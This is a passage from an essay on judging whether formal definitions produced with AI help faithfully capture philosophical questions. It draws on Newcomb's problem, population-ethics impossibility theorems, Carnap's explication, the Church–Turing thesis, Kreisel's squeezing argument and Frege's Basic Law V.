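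"Rational" is in a similar position. The two ways of calculating expected payoffs agree about nearly all familiar decisions. Studying for an exam, for example, makes a student more likely to pass and is also good evidence that they will. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions don't settle which theory is right.

Less familiar decisions help us a little more. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a fondness for smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking should apparently carry on, since stopping won't remove the gene. Yet stopping seems better if we judge by conditional probabilities, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. This seems to favor causal decision theory. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that people who notice a craving already have that evidence, and that lighting a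 cigarette adds nothing to it. If so, smoking is the better choice under both theories.

This case gives us some evidence about the definition of "rational" that doesn't depend on what we think about Newcomb's boxes. So judging the definition isn't quite the same task as answering the question, but it doesn't seem much easier.

### Theorems that leave the disputed word undefined

Both camps can also accept a result about Newcomb's problem. If we treat the contents of the boxes as fixed, no rule can always follow dominance and also always maximize expected payoff with conditional probabilities, because the two principles recommend different choices here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick presented the problem in 1969 as a conflict between principles of this kind. We can check that they conflict without deciding which one to give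 up.

Results like this are called impossibility theorems, and some of the best known are in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. An argument that goes back to Derek Parfit shows how they work. It compares three populations, with welfare measured so that any life above zero is worth living.

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
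| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| B | The same 10 billion people at 101, and another trillion at 1 | 2,010 billion | 1.99 |
| C | 1.01 trillion people at 2 | 2,020 billion | 2 |

Each of these claims is plausible:

1. A change is for the better if it benefits everyone who already exists and otherwise only adds people whose lives are worth living. So B is better than A.
2. If two populations are the same size, and one has more total welfare and shares it equally, then that one is better. So C is better than B.
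3. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
4. A vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living isn't better than ten billion people with excellent lives. So C isn't better than A.

The first three claims together contradict the fourth. Parfit called the view that C is better than A the Repugnant Conclusion.

In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a similar theorem from conditions that are harder to reject. He showed that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unwelcome consequences. One is the Repugnant Conclusion. Another is the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than people whose lives are worth living. His later theorems don't assume that every two populations are comparable or that "better than" is transitive, both of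 which the third claim above requires.

These theorems largely avoid the objection because they don't define "better". They cover every relation that anyone might mean by the word, and show that no such relation meets all the conditions. A reader can check whether each formal condition means the same as its informal version without having a view about which condition is false. A utilitarian who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and a critic who finds it absurd can agree on all of these judgments.

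A computer can also check whether the result needs each condition. In the example above, ranking populations by total welfare violates only the fourth claim, ranking them by average welfare violates only the first, and ranking them by the welfare of the best-off person violates only the second. A relation that ranks populations only where the first or second claim directly applies satisfies all but the third. Since any three of the claims are consistent, the contradiction needs all four. An AI could supply examples like these along with a theorem, and a proof assistant could check them.

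A reader can still make mistakes, such as accepting the first claim while picturing one extra happy person and not noticing that it also covers a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. The numbers in the table make sense only if welfare is measurable, which some philosophers deny.

A faithful theorem of this kind shows that anyone who accepts all the conditions is wrong about at least one of them, but not which one. Many utilitarians reject the fourth claim, and a few philosophers reject the third. The theorem leaves open whether the world would be better with more people in it. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes such theorems as a reason not to give an advanced AI a utility function at all, but the theorems don't settle whether that is the right conclusion.

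Harsanyi's theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, looks more ambitious because its conclusion sounds like an ethical theory. It assumes that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy a standard set of axioms, so the person acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. It assumes the same about a planner who chooses for society. It also assumes the Pareto principle, which is that the planner prefers one outcome to another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

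The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which makes the planner's utility depend only on the individuals' utilities. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each person, and the planner, an expected utility halfway between their utilities for those outcomes. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, perhaps with a constant added, always preserves these averages.

People often take this theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total of everyone's welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem's utilities describe preferences among gambles and needn't measure how well off anyone is. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, and the planner weights everyone equally. The planner can give two people welfare of 100 and 0, or give them 49 each. A utilitarian would choose the first option because it has more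 total welfare, 100 against 98. But the planner prefers the second because it has more total utility, 14 against 10. Judging whether Harsanyi proved utilitarianism therefore requires deciding whether these utilities measure welfare, which is part of what philosophers dispute.

### Dickens's test

In 2026 Michael Dickens proposed using AI to write philosophical proofs of this kind. He expects AI to be relatively bad at most philosophy, because people don't know how to train it well or judge its work, but he thinks proofs are an exception. The mathematics in the famous examples is often easier than undergraduate mathematics. The hard part is finding a set of axioms that leads to something new, and an AI can try many sets quickly. He doesn't expect it to be good at telling people which axiom to give up.

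His post also shows how easily a summary can omit a condition. It derived Harsanyi's conclusion from the Pareto principle and the assumption about individuals, but a commenter pointed out that the planner's preferences have to satisfy the axioms too.

Dickens asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, with different guidance in each. In one session, Claude proved that we can't escape Arrhenius's result by being uncertain about which moral theory is right. Dickens found this somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious. The commenter noticed that the proof never used Claude's axiom about agreement. In another session, Claude proved that no AI could satisfy five reasonable axioms about how an aligned AI should behave. This turned out to be a trivial special case of Sen's 1970 theorem that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a minimal respect for individual liberty.

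The remaining proof was about value systems that give weight both to maximizing welfare and to reducing the most severe complaint any individual has. Claude concluded that such a system either violates transitivity or collapses onto a single scale. But Dickens found that this conclusion followed from the definition of minimizing complaints alone, without the part about welfare. Claude had noticed this without being asked.

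This was a very small test, and Dickens gave the proofs only a quick check. A stronger model, or one that thought for longer, would probably do better. But the weaknesses he reported weren't invalid steps, so better mathematics alone wouldn't have fixed them. Software can flag an axiom that a proof never uses, and anyone could delete the part about welfare and see whether the proof still works. Lean would also have rejected another of Claude's axioms because its formal statement contained an "e.g.". But Lean couldn't have checked whether Claude's definition captured what people mean by minimizing complaints, and someone who thinks we can coherently care about both welfare and complaints would have good reason to doubt that it did.

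## Must a formalization match the original question at all?

A definition can fail to capture what people mean by a word and still be worth adopting. Rudolf Carnap thought that scientists adopt such definitions all the time and that philosophers should too. He called this explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes better. If good explications were enough, a reader checking an AI's formal statement could ask whether it improves on the original question instead of whether it matches it.

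### Carnap's four criteria

One of Carnap's examples is temperature. "Warmer" describes how things feel, and for scientific purposes physicists replaced it with a comparison of numbers on a thermometer. *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) gives four criteria for judging a replacement like this:

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, though a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature.
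2. Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules of use.
3. Fruitfulness: the new concept appears in many general laws, or in many theorems if it belongs to logic. Temperature appears in the gas laws.
4. Simplicity: the definition and the laws are simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, this matters only for choosing between explications that satisfy the other criteria.

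A replacement can meet each of these requirements to a greater or lesser degree, so a vague concept has no single correct explication. A good explication may even classify some clear cases differently from the original concept. Carnap's other example is the everyday concept of a fish, which used to include whales. Biologists replaced it with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales, because the new concept let them state more general truths.

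Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that whether a new concept is similar enough to the old one depends on what the new concept is for. Botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries but not strawberries, which works in botany but would ruin a recipe. He therefore recommends stating the purpose and the tests before proposing a definition.

He illustrates this with Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. Mineralogists want an ordering that helps them identify minerals and is easy to use. Diamond should come out harder than most minerals, and talc shouldn't come out hard at all. If one mineral is harder than a second, and the second is harder than a third, then the first should be harder than the third. On the proposed definition, one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark. This definition does well, although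 some minerals resist scratching more on one face than on another.

People could use the same procedure with an AI by writing down their tests before they see its definition. Software could check some of the tests, such as whether a formally defined relation is transitive. But Brun thinks nobody can check the overall result mechanically, because no exact rule determines how much similarity to give up for more fruitfulness.

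### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, and being given a different one doesn't help. He compared explication to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Suppose someone asks whether people ever act freely. An AI defines acting freely as acting without threats or physical force, and proves from uncontroversial facts that people often do. A court deciding whether a contract is binding might find this useful. But if the person wanted to know whether they could have chosen differently, given the laws of physics, the proof answers a different question.

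Brun replies that whether a new concept changes the subject depends on the task, so people can avoid changing the subject by specifying which uses of the old concept the new one must preserve. He concedes that Strawson has a point when the inquiry is about the old concept itself. Even then, trying out replacements can reveal that people were using a word in two ways.

Another common reply is that the subject stays the same if the new concept has the same function as the old one, a view discussed in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Huang 2023). This reply works well for "harder", but philosophers may disagree about a concept's function for the same reasons they disagree about the original question. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxers and two-boxers could each describe the function of "rational" in a way that supports their own choice, so choosing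 a function can also build in an answer.

So explication probably helps most when people want an answer for some further purpose and agree on that purpose. But people ask many philosophical questions mainly to find out whether something is true.

### What logicians ask of a formalization

Someone who formalizes an argument usually tries to preserve which conclusions follow from which premises. According to Reinmuth (2020), most writers on the subject require at least what logicians call correctness, meaning that the formalization doesn't turn an intuitively bad argument into a valid one.

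Suppose an AI formalizes "every action aims at some good" as "there is a good at which every action aims". The formalization implies that taking medicine and playing the flute aim at a common good. Few readers would infer that from the original sentence, so the formalization is incorrect. A reader can see this by checking one inference.

Correctness alone is too easy to achieve. Baumgartner and Lampert (2007) point out in *Adequate Formalization* that translating a whole sentence as a single letter *p* is always correct, because almost nothing follows from *p*. They therefore also require completeness: intuitively valid arguments must be valid when formalized.

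This second requirement is very hard to meet. "Cameron is a mother, therefore Cameron is a woman" seems valid, but it isn't formally valid if "mother" and "woman" are two unrelated predicates. One easy fix is to translate the premise as "Cameron is a mother and Cameron is a woman". This passes the test of correctness, but it puts the conclusion into the premise. Baumgartner and Lampert would analyze "mother" as "woman who has a child", so that the conclusion follows from the meaning of the word. They think there is no clear line between formalizing a sentence and analyzing its concepts.

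They do limit how much analysis is necessary. A formalization has to capture only the connections between statements in the text at hand. "If there is a mother, then somebody is a woman" requires an analysis of "mother", while "if there is a mother, then somebody loves Labhaoise" doesn't. Someone judging an AI's translation of a particular argument can therefore ignore most of what a word implies.

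Even a single formula has infinitely many consequences, so nobody can test every inference one at a time. Baumgartner and Lampert try to avoid this problem by comparing the conditions under which the sentence and the formula are true. Peregrin and Svoboda (2013) reply in *Criteria for logical formalization* that this approach creates more problems than it solves. They prefer to judge formalizations by the inferences they permit, and Reinmuth describes them as using versions of both correctness and completeness. In *Establishing Logical Forms*, Peregrin and Svoboda (2023) add that a logical form is just a formula that someone assigns to a sentence, not a structure hidden in thought or in the world. If so, a reader can't settle a dispute about two formalizations by finding out which one matches such a structure.

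### Judgments that correct each other

All these tests rely on judgments about which informal arguments are valid. But people often formalize an argument to find out whether it is valid.

Baumgartner and Lampert accept that, as a consequence, formalizing an argument can make its structure clear but can never show that the argument is a fallacy. On their view, if someone judges an argument valid and the formula comes out invalid, the formula is wrong. For example, a reader might think that "every action aims at some good" implies a single highest good. The counterexample about medicine and flutes would then show only that the formal statement misrepresented what the reader had in mind, not that the reader had reasoned badly.

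This seems too strong. Many people who hear the counterexample in ordinary words would say that they had made a mistake. Peregrin and Svoboda instead describe formalization as a search for reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. We test general rules and the inferences we accept against each other. When they conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep, and continue until they agree.

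Baumgartner and Lampert object that criteria become mere rules of thumb if we can overrule them. That is true, but we can still learn from a formal result while using it to judge whether the formalization is faithful. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a formal statement is faithful and 90% sure that the answer to the original question is "no". The AI then proves that the answer to the formal statement is "yes". If an unfaithful statement is equally likely to have either answer, whatever the real answer is, the reader should now be 44% sure that the statement is faithful, down from 80%, and 50% sure that the real answer is "yes", up from 10%.

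The calculation requires an estimate of faithfulness that doesn't already reflect the result. A reader who sees an unwelcome answer and then looks for defects in the definitions may count the same surprise twice. It would therefore be better to record this estimate before learning what the AI has proved, and revise it afterwards.

### Models that are false in known ways

Biologists study foxes and rabbits with equations that allow fractions of a rabbit and ignore hunters and changes in vegetation. These equations still explain why the two populations keep rising and falling out of step. Williamson (2018) argues in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* that philosophers should build more models of this kind. He thinks philosophers often look for exceptionless laws about human beings, who are too messy to have many.

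His example of a philosophical model is a lottery with 100,000 numbered tickets and one winner. Suppose you accept a statement if and only if it is at least 95% likely. You then accept that the winning number is at least 5,001, and you accept that it is at most 95,000. But you can't accept the combined statement, that it is between 5,001 and 95,000, because that is only 90% likely. Any other threshold between 0% and 100% leads to the same problem if the lottery is large enough.

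Nobody knows how many tickets a real lottery has sold as precisely as the model assumes, but that hardly affects the lesson. Williamson says that most models are "born refuted" because they contain false assumptions, and that models are replaced by better models. He thinks this protects against error, because philosophers who drop a true theory after misjudging one apparent counterexample may never return to it.

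This standard lets someone judging an AI's formalization accept some false assumptions that faithfulness would rule out, but it is harder to apply in one respect, because they have to know which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Williamson says philosophers are still learning the skill of telling a model's lessons from the side effects of simplification.

Models of knowledge usually treat people as logically perfect, so that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them. This may be harmless in a model of what one person knows about what another knows. But if the question is whether someone can know a thing without knowing everything that follows from it, the assumption already makes the answer "no". An AI could help by changing one assumption at a time and proving whether the conclusion still follows, though a person would still have to decide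 which changes are worth trying.

### Wang's doubts

In *On Formalization*, the logician Hao Wang (1955) doubts that formalizing a concept usually makes it clearer. He complains that the result is often a platitude in "pedantic obscurity", and he compares many attempts to use logic in philosophy to taking an airplane to visit a friend in the same town.

He allowed that formalization helps when people can't properly ask a question without it. Mathematicians needed an exact definition of a continuous curve before they could settle whether such a curve could fill a whole region of space. Turing's analysis of computation, a famously successful explication, likewise let mathematicians prove that some problems have no mechanical solution.

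Parts of Wang's essay are out of date. He wrote that nobody seemed to have made a serious attempt to prove all the theorems of even an elementary calculus textbook in a formal system, and Paulson (2023), in *Hao Wang on the formalisation of mathematics*, observes that the field is well past that stage. AI has also made formalizing an argument much less work. But the resulting translation can still be obscure, and the person who asked the question has to read it.

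Wang also noticed that exact theories are hard to discredit. Critics have to learn a new language first, and the parts of a theory support one another, so the worst that usually happens to it is neglect. This makes the number of theorems a poor measure of fruitfulness, because an AI can prove thousands of theorems about a definition that nobody needs. A definition is fruitful only if its theorems help with something people already wanted to understand.

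### Judging before and after use

Anyone who uses a word competently can start judging similarity as soon as the AI presents a definition. Fruitfulness can take much longer to judge. People were building thermometers in the early 1600s, but Émile Clapeyron didn't state the ideal gas law until 1834. Someone in 1650 could have seen that thermometer readings roughly matched what felt warm, but not how much physics would come to depend on them.

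AI could shorten the wait in mathematics and logic, where using a definition mostly means proving things with it. People can adopt a definition provisionally, see what follows, and replace it if the results are disappointing. They can do the same with a classification of minerals, because using a poor one for a few years does little harm.

Suppose doctors have to decide this week whether to withdraw life support from patients with an unusual brain injury, and ask whether these patients are conscious. An AI offers an exact definition that correctly classifies people who are awake and talking as conscious and people under deep anesthesia as unconscious. Under this definition, the patients aren't conscious. Another definition might classify all the clear cases the same way but count these patients as conscious. Years of research might show which definition was more fruitful, but the doctors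 can't wait for that, and they can't reverse a death. They have to judge now whether the definition captures what they meant by "conscious".

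## When have people recognized the right formalization of an unclear idea?

Logicians faced a similar judgment in the 1930s, with much less at stake, and seem to have got it right. They wanted an exact definition of an effective procedure, a method that someone could carry out with paper and pencil by following a finite list of exact instructions, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an effective procedure, but guessing an answer and seeing whether it looks plausible isn't.

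### Hilbert's decision problem

The logicians needed the definition to answer a question about first-order logic, which is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over objects. The question was whether there is an effective procedure that determines whether any given formula of this logic is provable. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected that there was such a procedure.

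If they had been right, nobody would have needed a definition. Someone would have presented a procedure, and everyone would have recognized it as effective, as they do with long multiplication. But to prove that no such procedure exists, a mathematician has to cover every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. If the definition leaves any of them out, the proof doesn't answer the question.

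One candidate had already failed in this way. In the 1920s logicians could hope that a class called the primitive recursive functions included every function that people can calculate by rule. Then Ackermann described one that it doesn't include.

### Church's definition

In 1934, Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, suggested a new definition to Kurt Gödel. The functions of whole numbers that people can calculate by an effective procedure would be exactly those they can define in Church's lambda calculus, where people calculate by repeated substitution. In this calculus, the number 2 becomes the instruction to apply a function twice, and 3 the instruction to apply it three times. To add them, you apply the function three times and then twice more.

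Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter by Church quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). He thought it might be better to state the generally accepted properties of effective procedures as axioms and work from those. Church didn't put his thesis forward publicly until April 1935, according to Sieg's *Step by Recursive Step* (2014).

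Church then had a better argument, because he and his student Stephen Kleene proved that his definition picks out the same functions as general recursiveness, a very different definition that Gödel himself had introduced in 1934. Church thought the agreement of two such natural definitions was evidence for both. Gödel apparently still wasn't persuaded, and his caution was reasonable, because two definitions can agree even if both leave out the same procedures. The logician Georg Kreisel later asked what rules out a systematic error of this kind.

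Church also argued that any function whose values people can derive step by step in a suitable system of logic is recursive. But he had to assume that each step is recursive. Anyone who doubted that effective procedures are always recursive could have the same doubt about the steps.

### Turing's human computer

Alan Turing's 1936 paper started from a person doing calculations. At the time, "computer" was a job title, and thousands of people did arithmetic by rule for businesses and governments.

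Suppose a clerk adds 47 and 38 on squared paper. The clerk looks at the 7 and the 8, writes 5, remembers to carry one, moves a column to the left, looks at the 4 and the 3, and writes 8. The clerk has to remember only whether there is something to carry, and this remains true if the numbers have a thousand digits. Turing made some general claims about such work:

1. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many kinds of symbol.
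2. The clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. Turing's example was that nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
3. The clerk can shift attention only a limited distance in one move.
4. What the clerk does next depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind.
5. Only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation.
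6. The work breaks down into simple steps, each of which changes at most one symbol.

He then described what we now call a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and symbol, a fixed table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Turing argued that if his claims about the clerk are correct, such a machine can do any calculation the clerk can do.

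Turing argued that the clerk could stop after any step and leave a note explaining how to go on. The note would supply everything the calculation needs from the clerk's state of mind. This was his answer to readers who might suspect that a state of mind is more than a setting inside a machine.

Turing's analysis convinced Gödel, who called it "most satisfactory". Church wrote in a review that Turing's version made the match with the ordinary notion of effectiveness "evident immediately". Nearly all logicians now accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every effective procedure.

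But Turing had also proved that his machines compute exactly the functions definable in Church's calculus, so Gödel had rejected one definition and accepted another equivalent to it. The two definitions came with different reasons for accepting them. Church's readers had to compare a familiar idea with an unfamiliar calculus, while Turing's readers could check six claims about a person with a pencil against their own experience of arithmetic.

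Gödel was wrong to reject the formalization at first. Wrongly rejecting a formalization usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one, and here it caused a delay of about two years. The case also suggests that people should ask an AI not just for a definition but also for reasons to accept it that start from things they already understand.

Turing's analysis probably comes closest to guaranteeing that a formalization is faithful, but someone still has to judge its claims about the clerk. Turing said that every argument for his thesis was ultimately an appeal to intuition. Later logicians have derived the thesis from formal axioms about computation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a proof convinces only people who already accept that the axioms describe effective procedures correctly. Even Gödel later objected to the fifth claim, arguing that a mind keeps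 developing and its states might increase without limit. This seems a better objection to a theory of the whole mind than to a description of someone following a fixed list of instructions.

A definition can also pick out the right functions without fully explaining the concept. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but thinks that Turing's work doesn't analyze what "computable" means. Turing machines operate on symbols, so we have to match symbols with numbers before we can say which numerical function a machine computes. Rescorla argues that supplying this match makes the analysis circular. This objection matters for understanding the concept, but not for simply answering Hilbert's question.

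### How the definition answered Hilbert's question

Once a definition was available, the negative answer followed quickly. In a modern version of the proof, each Turing machine is assigned a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine halts. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore decide which machines halt, which no machine can do.

This proves only that no *Turing machine* solves the decision problem. We also need the Church–Turing thesis to conclude that no effective procedure does. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier from his own definition, and he needed the thesis too.

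The logicians did roughly what the four-step plan recommends, and judging the definition was much easier than answering the question directly. Hilbert's assistants, Frank Ramsey and others had worked on the decision problem for years. They had solved special cases, such as formulas in which every predicate applies to a single object, but without an exact definition they could not prove that the general problem was unsolvable.

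Readers could also judge the six claims about the clerk without a view on whether the decision problem had a solution. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, people choose between definitions of "rational" by arguing about which boxes to take. The logicians also accepted an answer that some of them hadn't wanted. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their optimistic prediction from the next edition of their textbook, in 1938.

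A definition of computability can be faithful to Hilbert's question without being faithful to a question about physics. The many definitions of computability were attempts to capture what a person can do by following rules, so their agreement is little evidence about machines in general. But some people later read more into it, such as the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who took it to show that no kind of machine could compute more than a Turing machine. Turing's student Robin Gandy pointed out that some imaginary machines that obey Newton's laws, with parts that send messages at unlimited speed, could compute more.

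### Kreisel's squeezing argument

In 1967 Kreisel used a different method to justify the standard definition of logical validity. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true whatever objects there are and whatever its non-logical words mean. The standard definition requires only that it is true in every *model*, where a model is a set of objects and an interpretation of the non-logical words.

The standard definition counts a sentence as valid if it is true in every model, and a model's domain must be a set. The collection of all sets is too big to be a set, so a sentence could perhaps be true in every model but false about the universe of all sets. The standard definition would then count that sentence as valid when it isn't.

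Kreisel's argument that this never happens in first-order logic has three premises, which Eastaugh (2026) sets out in *From foundations to applications*:

1. If we can derive a sentence from the rules of first-order logic, it is informally valid. The rules start from valid sentences and never lead from valid sentences to an invalid one.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every model. A model in which it was false would be a counterexample.
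3. If a sentence is true in every model, we can derive it from the rules. This is Gödel's completeness theorem, from 1929.

Two sentences from the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* example illustrate Kreisel's argument. "If there is a good at which every action aims, then every action aims at some good" has a short derivation, so by the first premise it is valid. The converse, "If every action aims at some good, then there is a good at which every action aims", is false in a model with two actions and two goods, so by the second premise it isn't valid. By the completeness theorem, every first-order sentence has either a derivation or a counterexample, so the informal notion and the standard definition can't disagree about any of them. Church and Turing showed that no effective procedure can determine which of the two every sentence has, but Kreisel's argument doesn't require such a procedure.

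Philosophers call this a squeezing argument because it traps an informal notion between two exact ones and then shows that the exact ones coincide. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, points out that it is easy to find exact notions on either side. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. But not every man over five feet is over seven feet, so "tall" stays vague. Kreisel's argument succeeds because there is a theorem in logic that its two exact notions coincide.

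Smith also gives a version that requires readers to accept less. Even people who are unsure which enormous sets exist should agree that a sentence isn't valid if it is false when we interpret it as being about whole numbers. This is enough, because the proof of the completeness theorem shows that every sentence without a derivation has a counterexample of this kind.

### Do Kreisel's premises beg the question?

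Critics mostly object to the first premise, that everything derivable in classical logic is valid. Classical logic lets us derive "either *P* or not *P*" for any statement *P*. Intuitionists reject this because they think a mathematical statement is true only if we can construct a proof of it. Classical logic also lets us derive anything from a contradiction, which relevance logicians reject because they think premises must bear on a conclusion.

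Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, think that Kreisel assumed his readers would accept classical rules, because he was interested in validity as traditional mathematicians understood it. They quote Stephen Read's remark that someone who prefers another logic can run the same squeezing argument for that logic, if it has its own completeness theorem. So we can't use a squeezing argument to decide which logic is right.

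Smith accepts something like this. He doubts that people have a single untrained notion of validity. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid. Someone first has to decide that validity depends only on logical words, and that contradictory premises imply anything. The notion is still informal after these decisions, but Kreisel's argument can then show that it has exact boundaries. Kreisel seems to have thought that the notion mathematicians used was already clear enough.

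So the argument begs the question when it is used to decide which logic to adopt. But it gives people who already accept classical logic a good reason, which they lacked before, to believe that the standard definition classifies every first-order sentence correctly.

The third premise isn't entirely neutral either. Eastaugh observes that the completeness theorem is false if the only sets that exist are those whose membership a program can decide. So anyone who accepts Kreisel's argument must accept that other sets exist, which some philosophers of mathematics would dispute.

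Mathematics alone can't prove the link to the informal notion. Someone still has to affirm that the notion lies between the two exact ones, as a contributor to a logicians' mailing list points out in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*. But that can be much easier than judging a definition all at once, because the reader has to agree only that one condition is enough for validity and that another is necessary.

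### Was the idea clear before the definition?

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most ordinary words have "open texture", meaning that new cases can arise where past use of the word doesn't determine whether it applies. For example, until recently the woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who gave birth. Now they can be different people, and past use of the word "mother" doesn't determine which of them is the real mother.

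Waismann thought that mathematical terms were exempt. Shapiro (2025) disagrees in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, using computability as an example. He argues that in the early 1930s it wasn't settled whether a function counts as computable if calculating it would take more resources than the universe contains, or what to say about functions that have no value for some inputs. On the modern definition, a program computes such a function if it gives the value when there is one and otherwise produces no output, typically because it runs forever. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that a program should also report when there is no value. Shapiro thinks that earlier usage doesn't settle which view is right, and that there is no sharp fact about whether today's concept is the same as the old one.

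Gödel thought the sharp concept had existed all along and Turing helped people see it. If Shapiro is right instead, accepting Turing's definition was partly a decision about how to use a word, so it is less clear that anyone *recognized* the right formalization.

These disputes about the meaning of "effective" don't affect the answer to Hilbert's question. Counting only practical procedures as effective would rule out some of the procedures Turing allowed, and if none of his solves the decision problem, none of the remaining ones does either. The dispute about missing values is also irrelevant, because every formula is either provable or not.

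In Shapiro's example of "same size", the answer does depend on them. Are there more whole numbers than even numbers? One old principle is that a whole is greater than its part, which gives the answer "yes". Another is that two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members. We can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, so this principle gives the answer "no". The two principles never conflict for finite collections. Georg Cantor kept the second and gave up the first, and mathematicians followed him because his theory was so useful. But Paolo Mancosu has shown that a consistent, if clumsier, theory can keep the first. An AI that defined "same size" in Cantor's way and proved that there are equally many whole and even numbers would be reporting an answer already built into its definition.

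### Which philosophical questions are similar?

The formalizations of effective procedure and first-order validity are famous successes that people picked out with hindsight, so we can learn little from them about how often such judgments are right. They do suggest some conditions that help people judge correctly.

Logicians agreed on many clear cases of effective procedures, such as long multiplication. Definitions that people had reached by quite different routes also turned out to be equivalent, as did the new ones that Emil Post, Andrey Markov and others added. Most people also agree about ordinary examples of knowing, but since Gettier, philosophers have proposed many definitions of knowledge that classify the harder cases differently.

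Free will is a harder case, because a squeezing argument needs some condition that everyone accepts as sufficient for acting freely. Skeptics deny that anyone has ever acted freely, so they reject every example that their opponents would offer as clear.

It also helped that nobody's moral or political views depended on the definition of an effective procedure. But people on both sides of the abortion debate can often see what a definition of "person" would imply about a fetus before they decide whether to accept it. The history of computability gives little reason to expect them to agree on a definition.

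The questions that meet all these conditions are mostly about proof, computation and logical consequence, which are already close to mathematics. But settling a philosophical question doesn't always require a complete squeezing argument. It is enough if the disputed case satisfies a condition both sides accept as sufficient, or fails one both accept as necessary. For example, if everyone agrees that nobody can know something false, we can settle some questions about knowledge without defining it.

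An AI could search for such conditions and prove which cases they cover. This wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers might agree that an act is rational if both decision theories recommend it, and irrational if neither does. But the theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, so neither condition applies to either choice.

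## When have formalizations that looked right proved wrong?

Gottlob Frege wanted to know whether arithmetic is part of logic. He planned to define the numbers in logical terms and derive the laws of arithmetic from laws of logic alone. His *Begriffsschrift* (1879) supplied most of the logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic*, his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (two volumes, 1893 and 1903) added an axiom, Basic Law V, which he also took to be logical but which was wrong.

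### Frege's Basic Law V

Basic Law V formalizes the idea that every concept has an extension, which is roughly the collection of things that fall under it. The extension of "planet", for example, is the collection of all planets. The axiom states that two concepts have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things fall under both. This could pass for a harmless definition of "extension".

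Frege was the main judge of whether his Basic Law V was faithful, and he was careful. He wrote in the first volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* that any dispute over his system would be about this law, but he still held that it was purely logical. Around 1901 Bertrand Russell found that it leads to a contradiction.

Call something an *outsider* if it is the extension of some concept that it doesn't fall under. The collection of all planets is an outsider because it isn't itself a planet. Let *r* be the extension of the concept "outsider".

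1. Suppose *r* is an outsider. Then *r* is the extension of some concept *F* that *r* doesn't fall under. But *r* is also the extension of "outsider", so by Basic Law V the same things fall under *F* and "outsider". Since *r* doesn't fall under *F*, it isn't an outsider, which contradicts what we supposed.
2. So *r* isn't an outsider. But then *r* is the extension of a concept that it doesn't fall under, namely "outsider", and this makes it an outsider after all.

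Russell described the problem in a letter to Frege in 1902, when the second volume was nearly in print. Frege responded with "both dismay and admiration" (Deutsch, Marshall and Irvine 2024). In Frege's logic a contradiction implies every statement, so his system could prove both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. If an AI added the same axiom and logic to a proof assistant, the software would accept both proofs.

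Nobody found the fault in Frege's system for about eight years, but a reader can check Russell's argument in a few minutes without having a view on what extensions are or whether arithmetic is part of logic. Finding the fault was also much easier than answering Frege's question, which philosophers still dispute.

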